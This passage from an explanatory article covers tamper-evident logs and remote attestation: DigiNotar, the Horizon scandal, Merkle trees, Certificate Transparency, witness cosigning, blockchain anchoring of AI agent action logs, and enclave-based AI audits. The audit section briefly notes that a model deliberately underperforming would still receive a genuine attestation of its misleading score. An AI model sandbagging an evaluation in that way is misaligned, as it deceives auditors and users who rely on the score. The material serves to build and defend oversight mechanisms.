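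Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. DigiNotar had kept the issuing servers' logs on those same servers, where the intruder had administrator rights, and the investigators found signs of tampering. The log entries might still be evidence of what had happened, but they could not show that nothing else had. The servers also held serial numbers that matched no known certificate.

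This made the damage very hard to repair. Browsers normally accept a trusted issuer's certificates unless the issuer has listed them as revoked, so they accept a false certificate that nobody has discovered. Since DigiNotar could not say what it had issued, browser makers could not block only the bad certificates, and they stopped trusting the company altogether. The Dutch government took over operation of its systems, and in September DigiNotar went bankrupt. The affair added to the case for Certificate Transparency, under which issuers enter certificates in public logs that outsiders can check.

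### Horizon

DigiNotar's investigators knew not to trust its logs, but the British Post Office trusted Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and ran for its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfalls for which the Post Office held them responsible. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded repayment and often prosecuted. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people on evidence that was false because of software faults, according to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

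In December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete transactions in branch accounts remotely, and had done so. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone outside a branch could alter its accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In the early version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could appear under the subpostmaster's user name. Fujitsu kept a log of its most privileged users, but until July 2015 it recorded only when they signed on and off. A subpostmaster who suspected interference therefore had no reliable record to check. This doesn't show that remote changes caused most of the shortfalls, and bugs were a large part of the problem.

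Better logging would not have fixed the bugs either, because a hash chain preserves wrong balances as well as right ones. Some branches used a system called Capture before Horizon, and it ran without a network. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in 2026 that Capture had relied on corrupted floppy disks and that "the program was wrong".

### The rule on computer evidence in 2026

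From 1984 English law required anyone relying on a computer's records to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. Parliament repealed the requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended doing so in 1997. Since 2000 criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it may not have been. Once there is such evidence, the party relying on the computer has to prove that it was working correctly.

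As Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, a defendant without access to the system is unlikely to have the evidence needed to rebut the presumption that a computer is reliable, and in the Horizon cases the system belonged to the prosecutor. It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone had quoted it. The UK Government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. These explanations are compatible, because a presumption in favour of the computer does the most harm when the people who know about its faults do not disclose them.

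In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked whether to change the presumption. It suggested that any change should cover evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces a Lords debate of 10 March 2026 on Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment to abolish the presumption. The amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment, as the government preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure.

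Ministers from successive governments had resisted abolishing the presumption, arguing that nearly every criminal case involves computer evidence and that prosecutions would slow down. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, answered with examples from a minister's own letter. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. He was willing to try the procedural route, but said it left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

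On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) considered draft rules and discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. It approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft is much narrower than the withdrawn amendment and is meant to help courts and lawyers comply with existing hearsay law. That law includes a section requiring a party who relies on computer output to prove the accuracy of any information from a person on which the output depends. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the hearsay rules, so the presumption was still in place that summer.

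In the March debate, Baroness Kidron had asked how people could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it, as Parallel Parliament records. Disclosure rules could give defendants that access, but only to records that exist. A subpostmaster who obtained Fujitsu's log of privileged users from 2012 would have learned when someone signed on, but not what that person changed. Under the presumption, a gap like this counts against the defendant, whereas the rule that Parliament repealed would have left the prosecutor to fill it.

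## What does an outside witness add to a log?

In the four-entry example, only a customer who had written down the hash 161 could tell that the cloud account's owner had rewritten the chain. A witness is an outside party that makes this kind of check routinely. It receives regular checkpoints, which are signed fingerprints of the whole log at one moment, and countersigns each one after checking that entries have only been added since the last.

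Halo-record is a small open-source program that records the actions of AI agents in a hash chain. An outside witness can expose a rewritten chain by periodically storing just two numbers, the count of records and the latest hash, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. The count also exposes deleted entries at the end of the log, because a log that had 100 entries at noon cannot have 95 at one o'clock. A company that runs the witness itself proves nothing to its customers. Halo-record's author, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service.

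With a plain hash chain, though, the witness has to process every new entry to check that the log still continues from the old hash. This is slow for a large log and may expose confidential data to the witness. Most public logs avoid both problems by arranging their hashes in a tree.

### Merkle trees

Suppose the payments company's log has eight entries. The company hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this pairing and hashing until one hash is left. This last hash, the root, depends on all eight entries. The table names each hash after the entries it covers.

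| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | 1–8 |
| Halves | 1–4, 5–8 |
| Pairs | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Single entries | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

A customer who knows the root wants proof that the log contains entry 3. The company sends her the entry and three hashes: 4, 1–2 and 5–8. She then takes three steps:

1. She hashes entry 3 and combines the result with hash 4 to get 3–4.
2. She combines 1–2 with 3–4 to get 1–4.
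3. She combines 1–4 with 5–8 to get 1–8, and compares it with the root she knows.

If the company had altered the entry, her result would not match the root, and the company has no practical way to find other hashes that would make it match. She does not need to see the other seven entries. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof needs 20 hashes for a log of about a million entries and 30 for a log of about a billion.

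The same tree can prove that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose a witness stored the root when the log had six entries, so that root combined hashes 1–4 and 5–6. When the log has eight entries, the company sends the new root and three hashes: 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The witness combines 1–4 with 5–6 and checks that the result matches the stored root. It then combines 5–6 with 7–8 to get 5–8, combines 1–4 with 5–8, and checks that the result matches the new root. Because 1–4 and 5–6 went into both roots, the first six entries cannot have changed. If the owner had replaced account 47 with account 12 in entry 2, hash 1–4 would be different, and the company could not produce hashes that fit both roots.

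### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency puts the list of issued certificates, which DigiNotar had kept on its own servers, in logs that other organisations run. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, describes the usual sequence:

1. The issuer sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
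3. The issuer puts these promises into the final certificate.
4. The browser checks that the certificate contains enough promises, and rejects it otherwise.
5. Monitors download the logs' new entries, check that each log has only grown, and alert the owners of the websites concerned.

Mozilla requires promises from two different log operators for certificates valid for up to 180 days, and three promises for those valid longer (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). These requirements don't stop an issuer from issuing a false certificate, but they give the website's owner, who knows which certificates the site asked for, a chance to notice one. Monitors caught the issuer Symantec this way when false certificates appeared in the logs.

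The browser accepts a promise that the certificate is in the log, without proof. Requesting proof from the log would take time and reveal to the log's operator which sites the user visits, and no major browser is known to do it. A dishonest operator can therefore sign a promise and leave the certificate out of the log, and monitors will never see the certificate.

Chrome has a partial remedy. Users who opt in send Google a random sample of the certificates they encounter, and Google checks that the logs contain them. If Chrome samples each certificate with probability *p*, and an attacker shows false certificates to such users *n* times, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The check therefore works much better against mass surveillance than against a careful attack on one journalist. With a 1% sample, the chance of detection is about 63% if the attacker uses false certificates 100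 times, but only 1% if the attacker does so once.

### Split views

Merkle proofs check entries against a root, so they protect readers only if everyone has the same root. The payments company's owner could keep two logs, showing the regulator one in which account 12 made the second deployment and the engineers the true one, in which account 47 did. Each log only grows, and each reader's proofs work. This is called a split view, and neither reader can detect it from their own copy.

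If the regulator and the engineers compared roots, they would discover it immediately. Researchers call this comparison gossip and have proposed many ways to automate it. But browsers have no standard way to talk to each other, and home routers and firewalls often make them hard to reach. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) quotes an assessment that gossip had "next to no deployment in the wild".

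Comparing notes also fails if the notes pass through the system under audit. *Fortress* (2026) considers users of a service who can reach each other only through its server. The server can show Alice one version and Bob another, then alter their messages so that the versions seem to agree. Signing the messages does not solve this if Alice gets Bob's public key from the same server, because she may receive a false one. An engineer at the payments company who emailed the regulator from the company's own mail system would have the same problem.

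Treitz used Tamarin to work out whom each part of Certificate Transparency can hold responsible for a violation. Tamarin is a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can also prove that none exist under given assumptions. The evidence had to identify every party that caused a violation and no innocent one.

- Plain Certificate Transparency identifies a dishonest issuer only if the log and the monitor are honest. A dishonest log can hide the certificate from the monitor.
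- Gossip lets an honest monitor prove that a log has shown different histories. It still cannot show whether an issuer did anything wrong, because the roots that users pass on do not contain the certificate.
- Chrome's sampling identifies dishonest issuers even when logs are dishonest, but only for certificates that Google's monitor actually receives, and only if that monitor is honest.

The monitor could receive a false certificate and ignore it. Treitz therefore sketched an extension in which the monitor gives the user a signed receipt. If the certificate later turns out to be false, the website's owner can use the receipt to show that the monitor received it. Nobody has deployed this extension, which relies on the user to keep the receipt and the owner to ask for it.

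Most browsers have neither sampling nor gossip, so their users depend on the logs. The browsers that Treitz examined trust seven or eight log operators and require promises from at least two. A dishonest issuer can choose which two, so it needs to corrupt only two operators.

### Witnesses that countersign

With witnesses, readers no longer have to find each other. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed that anyone who issues important statements, such as log checkpoints or software updates, should first send each one to a group of independent witnesses. The witnesses check what they can and countersign, and users reject any statement with too few signatures.

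The user can check the witnesses' signatures without contacting anyone, which matters if an attacker controls the user's internet connection and can block access to honest logs. Suppose a government orders a software maker to send a backdoored update to a single phone. Perhaps nobody else would ever see that update unless the maker had to show it to many outside witnesses first. The witnesses may not recognise the backdoor, but they can record that two different programs carry the same version number.

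Collecting thousands of separate signatures would be slow and make each statement large. Syta and colleagues' system, CoSi, arranges the witnesses in a tree. Each witness combines its own signature with those of the witnesses below it, so the user receives a single signature, typically under 100 bytes, plus a note of which witnesses were missing. In tests with simulated long-distance delays, about 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in roughly two seconds. Collecting the signatures individually became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses.

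Meiklejohn and colleagues chose a simpler design with fewer witnesses, who never communicate with each other:

1. The log sends its new checkpoint to every witness.
2. Each witness checks the log's signature and replies with the latest checkpoint it already holds.
3. The log sends a proof that the new checkpoint extends the old one.
4. If the proof is correct, the witness stores the new checkpoint, and it signs the checkpoint for readers who ask.
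5. A reader collects signatures from the witnesses and accepts the checkpoint if enough of them have signed it.

A checkpoint takes 112 bytes, so a witness can keep millions of them in a few hundred megabytes. Checking a proof for a log of 67 million entries took about six microseconds when the log had grown by 30 entries and the witness had saved some earlier hashes. In simulations, a new checkpoint gained enough acceptances in 0.3 to 3.1 seconds, nearly all of it spent on network delay and retries. Readers set their own rules, and one might always require a particular witness's signature.

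### How many signatures are enough?

An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting histories, while a dishonest one may sign both. Suppose there are N witnesses, *d* of them dishonest, and readers require *t* signatures. A split view needs *t* signatures on each history, or 2*t* in all. The honest witnesses supply at most one each and the dishonest ones at most two, so the most the attacker can get is

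(N − *d*) + 2*d* = N + *d*

The attack therefore works only if 2*t* is no more than *N* + *d*, so *d* must be at least 2*t* − *N*. With ten witnesses and seven required signatures, an attacker needs control of the log and at least four dishonest witnesses.

Requiring more signatures makes this attack harder but an outage more likely, because the log cannot get a new checkpoint accepted when too many witnesses are offline. The last column below assumes ten witnesses that fail independently and are each online 90% of the time.

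| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Absent witnesses needed to block a checkpoint | Chance of an outage at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 1.3% |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 7% |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 26% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 65% |

If readers require signatures from only five of the ten witnesses, the log keeper can get both histories signed without any witness's knowing help, by showing one history to five honest witnesses and the other to the remaining five.

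Dishonest witnesses can also cause an outage by refusing to sign. If a checkpoint needs seven signatures, three dishonest witnesses can neither split the view nor block the checkpoint, and no other threshold protects as well against both attacks. Möller worked out the general rule in 2023 on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source project for public logs. The threshold must exceed two thirds of the witnesses, so a group needs at least four members to tolerate one dishonest member.

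The formula counts dishonest witnesses but does not measure how hard they are to corrupt. In a later exchange on the same list, Dahlberg (2025) suggested a policy of 8 signatures out of 15 for a particular set of witness devices. By the formula, an attacker who controls the log then needs only one dishonest device. The exchange includes a defence of this apparently weak policy: the easiest way to attack the devices may be through their software updates, and a malicious update could compromise all fifteen as easily as one. A threshold of 11 would then add little security and cause more outages.

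### Public witness networks in 2026

Volunteers look after the fifteen devices, called ArmoredWitnesses. The devices run open-source software whose updates are recorded in a separate public log. Spreading them around the world protects against theft and power cuts, but they don't represent fifteen independent organisations, because one team, Google's TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network, according to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*.

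Several other public witnesses are not yet meant for serious use. Google has witnesses for development and staging (final testing before full service) but is still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* also lists testing and staging witnesses. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users of "decent odds of encountering bugs" and says that failures do not page anyone.

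Sigsum has a policy for production use, which names two logs and three witnesses. Three companies run the witnesses, but Rudberg (2026) acknowledges in *Named policies for Sigsum* that all three have the same parent company. A court order or a dishonest executive at the parent might affect all three witnesses. The project expects to publish stronger policies as more witnesses become available. Users of age, a file-encryption program, can use the existing policy to check that they have a genuine release.

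These cases show why it matters who picks the witnesses. In CoSi, the authority being checked chooses the witnesses and publishes the list. If the payments company could do the same, it might choose ten firms that depend on it for business, and its customers would see ten valid signatures. Customers can avoid this by deciding which witnesses to accept, as Meiklejohn and colleagues' design allows, but few will research ten firms, so a browser maker or a regulator would probably choose for them.

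Witnessing may soon become part of ordinary web certificates. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, would have each issuer keep a log of everything it issues. Each certificate would contain a proof that it is in the log, the issuer's signature, and countersignatures from outsiders who have checked the log. Some of these outsiders would also keep full copies of the log, called mirrors. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* requires companies that join Chrome's trial of the system to run a mirror.

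### Anchoring a log to a blockchain

If one company's AI agent asks another company's agent to do something and the result causes harm, each company has a log and a reason to alter it. The two companies may have no witness that both trust. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) addresses this case with a logging system for AI agents.

The recorder puts each action into a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 actions. It combines the tree's root with the previous one and publishes the result on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. The actions themselves stay private. The paper compares this with four alternatives, including a timestamping authority, a service that signs a hash together with the current time.

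| Anchor | What a reader must trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand | What survives if the operator fails | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The operator | Not applicable | Nothing | None |
| Signed hash | The signing key | Whose key to accept | The hash, if the operator delivered it | Negligible |
| Public log | The log's operator | Which log | The hash, if others copied it | Low |
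| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority | The hash, if others copied it | Low |
| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps working | Nothing | The hash | Medium |

Bindschaedler and colleagues built only the blockchain version, so the comparison rests on argument rather than experiment. They recommend a blockchain only for parties who have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. For a company's internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient, and for two parties with an agreed auditor, a public log or timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper.

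"Nothing" in the table is also slightly overstated. A reader has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, which the operator publishes separately. The parties also need an arrangement for keeping and disclosing the underlying records. The blockchain replaces an agreement about whose fingerprint to trust, but getting the records may be most of the work in a dispute.

In tests on simulated agent activity, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The slowest 1% took about 30 milliseconds, because the program signs a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event. Either delay would add little to the time an agent spends waiting for a web page or a database.

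Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a secondary network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or about $6,900 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated these figures by measuring 100 transactions on a test network and multiplying by assumed fees, so the real cost could be quite different.

They also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten places. The hash chain alone detected 90% of edits and deletions, missing only changes to the last event, because no later event contains its hash. Adding the Merkle trees raised this to 100%, provided the auditor still has the hashes the recorder committed before the tampering. Only the blockchain version detected a split view.

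### Entries between two checkpoints

An outside fingerprint protects an entry only once the entry is under a checkpoint. The number of entries still open to rewriting is therefore at most the number that arrive between two checkpoints:

rewritable entries = entries per second × seconds between checkpoints

If the payments company logs six deployments an hour, 144 entries are open to rewriting just before it sends its midnight hash. An hourly hash would reduce that to six. If Chandel's service logged every message, at two million a second, a checkpoint every ten seconds would still leave up to 20 million entries open to rewriting.

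Agent Flight Recorder makes a checkpoint after a fixed number of events instead. At one event a second, Bindschaedler and colleagues' figures for the cheaper network give this trade-off:

| Events per checkpoint | Time between checkpoints | Cost per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

On average, only half of an interval's entries are exposed to tampering, but an insider can choose when to act. The cloud account's owner could switch off the approval rule at 12:05 a.m., switch it back on at 12:15, and have nearly a day to clean up the log before the firm receives the next hash. So the interval should be shorter than the time a thief needs to do the damage and remove the traces.

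The owner can also lengthen the interval by not sending the hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this among their system's limits, along with blockchain outages, during which the agent keeps working and the unprotected part of the log keeps growing. For a late checkpoint to raise suspicion, the payments company's customers need to know that a hash is due at midnight, and somebody has to check soon afterward that it arrived.

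### False and missing entries

A witness checks that new entries have been added to a log without changing the earlier ones, and does not judge the content of the entries. A witness for a log of device software, for example, cannot tell whether the software is legitimate, according to transparency.dev. Witnesses could have helped a Horizon subpostmaster only by showing that someone had altered a balance after a checkpoint.

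Missing entries are harder to deal with, because an action that never enters the log leaves no gap in the count. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee completeness. If an agent bypasses the recorder, or the operator suppresses an event before it is written, the log will still look complete. They suggest running the recorder on attested hardware, which could make it harder to bypass. They also accept Schneier and Kelsey's point that nothing protects entries written after a break-in.

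An issuer can leave a certificate out of the Certificate Transparency logs, but browsers that require logging will then reject it. Sigsum's verification tool likewise rejects a software signature that comes without proof of logging. The payments company could do the same by having its servers refuse any new version without proof that a witnessed log contains it. A thief could still deploy a bad version, but only by creating a permanent record of it. The cloud account's owner could turn off the servers' check, so the rule works best when outsiders enforce it, as browser makers do for certificate issuers.

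### A fingerprint without its data

If the payments company loses its records in a fire, the outside firm can use its hash to detect any false replacement, but not to restore the originals. A dishonest owner may therefore prefer destroying the whole log to altering one line, because only the destruction could look like an accident.

Somebody outside therefore needs a copy of the data as well. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) announced a plan to close a public certificate log after placing its contents in the Internet Archive and a separate archive of such logs. Mirrors in the proposed new certificate system would copy log contents continuously. Copying public certificates mainly requires storage. The payments company's log, however, may contain customers' names and payment amounts, so every full copy is another place from which the data can leak. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt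 each event under a separate key, so an operator can show an auditor three events from a log of a thousand without revealing the other 997. But the operator then holds the keys, and evidence that only the operator can decrypt may become unavailable when a dispute begins.

### The certificates that nobody noticed

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate issuer Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet company that runs a service at that address. Millions of devices use the service to find the numerical addresses of websites. Someone who had one of these certificates and its secret key, and who controlled a user's connection, could have impersonated the service if the user's device trusted Fina.

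Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had entered the address by mistake. It had also submitted them to public logs, where anyone could have found them, but the first public warning, a post on the forum Hacker News, came on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first certificate. Fina had revoked several of the certificates within minutes, but one issued in May 2025 remained valid for over three months.

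Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the unauthorized certificates, because it operates certificate logs and sells a monitoring service that warns customers about certificates they did not request. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists three reasons why the company missed them. Its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It had too many certificates to review by hand and had not built good enough filters. It had also not turned on alerts for all its own domains, because the unfiltered alerts were too numerous.

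Even after outsiders noticed, the warning took time to reach the right people. Cloudflare misfiled two reports sent through its programme for security researchers on 2 and 3 September. Its staff responded later on 3 September to a message on a public mailing list. That day Zhang (2025) told a Mozilla mailing list in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina revoked them the next morning.

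Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said it had destroyed the secret keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did, so the risk was mainly to Windows users.

The logs did make the aftermath easier than DigiNotar's. Cloudflare searched them for every certificate issued for its names and found no other unauthorised ones. But the search covered only logged certificates. Most of the software that connects to 1.1.1.1 does not require proof of logging, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and they would have worked just as well. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. It promised better alerts for its own addresses and said it was working to extend the logging requirement to software other than browsers.

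## Can attested hardware be the last link?

Suppose the owner of the payments company's cloud account installs a version of the log recorder that leaves out every deployment by account 47. Each checkpoint still extends the last, so the witnesses countersign them all. To rule this out, an outsider needs to know which program wrote the log. Attestation is meant to provide this through a statement, signed by the hardware, of which software is running on it.

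### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Permanent code starts a boot loader, which starts the operating system, which starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a register, a small store of data that a security chip protects. Software can only extend the register, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new hash together, so it cannot write a value of its choice.

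The three-digit hash from the four-entry log illustrates this. The register starts at 0, and each new value is the last three digits of (previous value + fingerprint) × 37.

| What starts | What measures it | Fingerprint | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | Permanent code | 21 | 777 |
| Operating system | Boot loader | 58 | 895 |
| Log recorder | Operating system | 33 | 336 |

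If the owner substitutes a recorder with fingerprint 34, the register ends at 373 instead of 336. Although the owner can overwrite the log, the altered recorder can only extend the register. With a real hash function, nobody has a practical way to find an extension that leads back to 336. Restarting the machine resets the register but also restarts the measuring.

The owner could instead alter the boot loader to report false fingerprints for whatever follows. That fails because the permanent code hashes the boot loader before running it. Nothing measures the permanent code, so everyone has to trust that the manufacturer wrote it correctly and made it unchangeable.

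Finally, the chip signs the register with a secret key that software should not be able to read. Measured boot exposes the change to anyone who reads the signed value and knows it should be 336, but it does not stop the altered recorder from running.

### Who vouches for the chip

Checking such a signature from a distance is called remote attestation. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the roles involved. Their document, also known as RFC 9334, is an informational publication of the Internet Engineering Task Force rather than a formal standard. At the payments company the roles might fall out like this:

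| Role | Who has it | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The machine running the log recorder | Very little, if the chip works as designed |
| Endorser | The chip maker | Certify the key of a fake chip |
| Reference value provider | The firm that publishes the recorder's expected hash | Publish the hash of a recorder that skips entries |
| Verifier | An audit firm | Approve a machine that failed the check |
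| Relying party | A regulator | Nothing, since the regulator is the one to deceive |

The audit firm sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register. The firm then checks that the chip maker has certified the signing key, that the number is the one it sent, and that the register matches the published value. It reports the result to the regulator. The random number stops the owner from replaying a report from before the recorder changed. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces a report. Start-up measurements also show only what the machine loaded, so an intruder who takes over the recorder while it is running may leave them unchanged.

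One organisation can hold several roles. If the payments company publishes the expected hash and also acts as the verifier, the regulator must again take the company's word. Even when a different organisation holds each role, the chain ends at the chip maker and at whoever publishes the hashes.

The chip maker has a regress of its own. If the factory generates keys on another computer and copies them onto the chips, it needs further keys to protect them on the way, and those keys need protection too. Birkholz and colleagues call these "recursive problems". Physical security has to end the regress, and in some factories that means only locked doors and limited access. Generating the key inside the chip makes the problem easier, but the factory still has to make sure that it certifies the right key.

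### An attested recorder

Knowing which program started helps little if the owner can then alter the program's memory. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is meant to prevent this. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps other software out, including the cloud provider's. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Amazon's Nitro protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the technology lets different parties run the chip, secure it and control the data.

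If the payments company put its recorder in an enclave, the recorder could generate a signing key there and include the matching public key in its attestation. Anyone who found an entry signed with that key would have good reason to think the approved program had written it. The owner could no longer type a false line into the log at noon, or quietly swap in a recorder that skips account 47.

A witness catches changes to a record after a checkpoint covers it, while an attested recorder makes it harder to fabricate the record before then. Using one does not remove the need for the other. For instance, the owner could restart the recorder from last week's copy of the log, and an outsider would need a checkpoint from after that copy was made to notice.

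Attestation does not show that the approved program is correct. If Fujitsu had run Horizon in an enclave, the chip would have correctly identified the faulty software producing the balances. Attestation also does not show that the program's inputs are true. If the deployment system sends the recorder a record that account 12 made a deployment, the recorder will sign an entry for account 12, even if the record is false.

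Attestation may not even show which machine is at the other end of a connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert an attested connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the user noticing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The affected systems included one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

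### Private Cloud Compute

Normally nobody outside a cloud company can check which software its servers run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out a system that Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It ties attestation to a public log:

1. Apple enters the hashes of each software release for its servers in a log that can only grow.
2. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed, and attests to that code.
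3. The user's device checks that the attested hashes match a release in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

Apple could still write a release that copies users' data, but it would have to record that release in a permanent public log before any device would accept it. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect, but gives itself up to 90 days after the log entry. A phone may therefore accept a release that no outsider has yet been able to read.

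Inspection has found at least one serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the published software that could have undermined the system's privacy guarantees. Apple paid a $150,000 reward for it. A server with this flaw would have passed attestation because it was running exactly the software Apple had published.

A more basic objection, from Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), is that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. In RFC 9334's terms, Apple is the endorser and the reference value provider. It also runs the servers and writes the software the phone uses to verify them. The public log constrains Apple's choice of software, but a phone could not tell if Apple certified a key for a machine that was not what it seemed.

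In June 2026, Apple announced that the system would also run in Google's data centres, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) of Google Cloud. The servers there use Intel processors, Nvidia graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on hardware from at least two independent makers, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. A forger would then have to defeat each maker's hardware. Apple also keeps an append-only list of every Google machine in the service. Apple alone still decides which software its devices will accept. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

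### Auditing an AI model inside an enclave

Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves to let two parties who distrust each other run a test together. An AI developer wants to keep its model secret. The auditor wants to keep the test questions secret, because a developer who had seen them could train the model to pass. Their procedure is as follows:

1. An enclave starts from a public software image, generates a key and attests to both.
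2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then upload the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. This goes into a public log.
5. When members of the public later use the model, another enclave checks that its hash matches the one in the log and refuses to run a different model.

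Without the last step, a developer could submit a careful model for testing and sell a different one. The step also catches mix-ups between versions.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves and ran three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The prototype could not use a graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs such models. The table compares three of their set-ups, with accuracy measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A token is a word or part of a word.

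| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave made the model only about 10% slower, but it multiplied the cost by 2.2 because it needed a larger rented machine. The paper also reports that, without an enclave, running the model on an ordinary processor costs 21.7 times as much as on a graphics processor. Moving from a graphics processor to the enclave therefore costs about 48 times as much. Most of this increase comes from giving up the graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times on graphics processors that support protected execution. The lower accuracy comes largely from compressing the model to fit into the enclave's memory.

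The signed statement proves only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. The test may not measure anything worth knowing, and a model that deliberately underperforms would get a genuine attestation of its misleading score.

Everyone also has to trust Amazon, which in this prototype supplies both the protected hardware and the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. That strengthens the evidence for the score but weakens secrecy, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak the model or the questions.

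### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

A server's main memory sits in modules outside the processor. In 2025 university researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the rest of the machine. Two more attacks followed in September 2026, and one of them doesn't need an interposer.

| Attack | Year | Access needed | What fell | Equipment |
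|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Physical | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| WireTap | 2025 | Physical | Intel SGX's attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Physical | Secret keys on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and trust in Intel's attestation | About the same as WireTap |
| DDRop | 2026 | Physical, plus control of the server's software | Integrity on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and Intel TDX's attestation | $159 |
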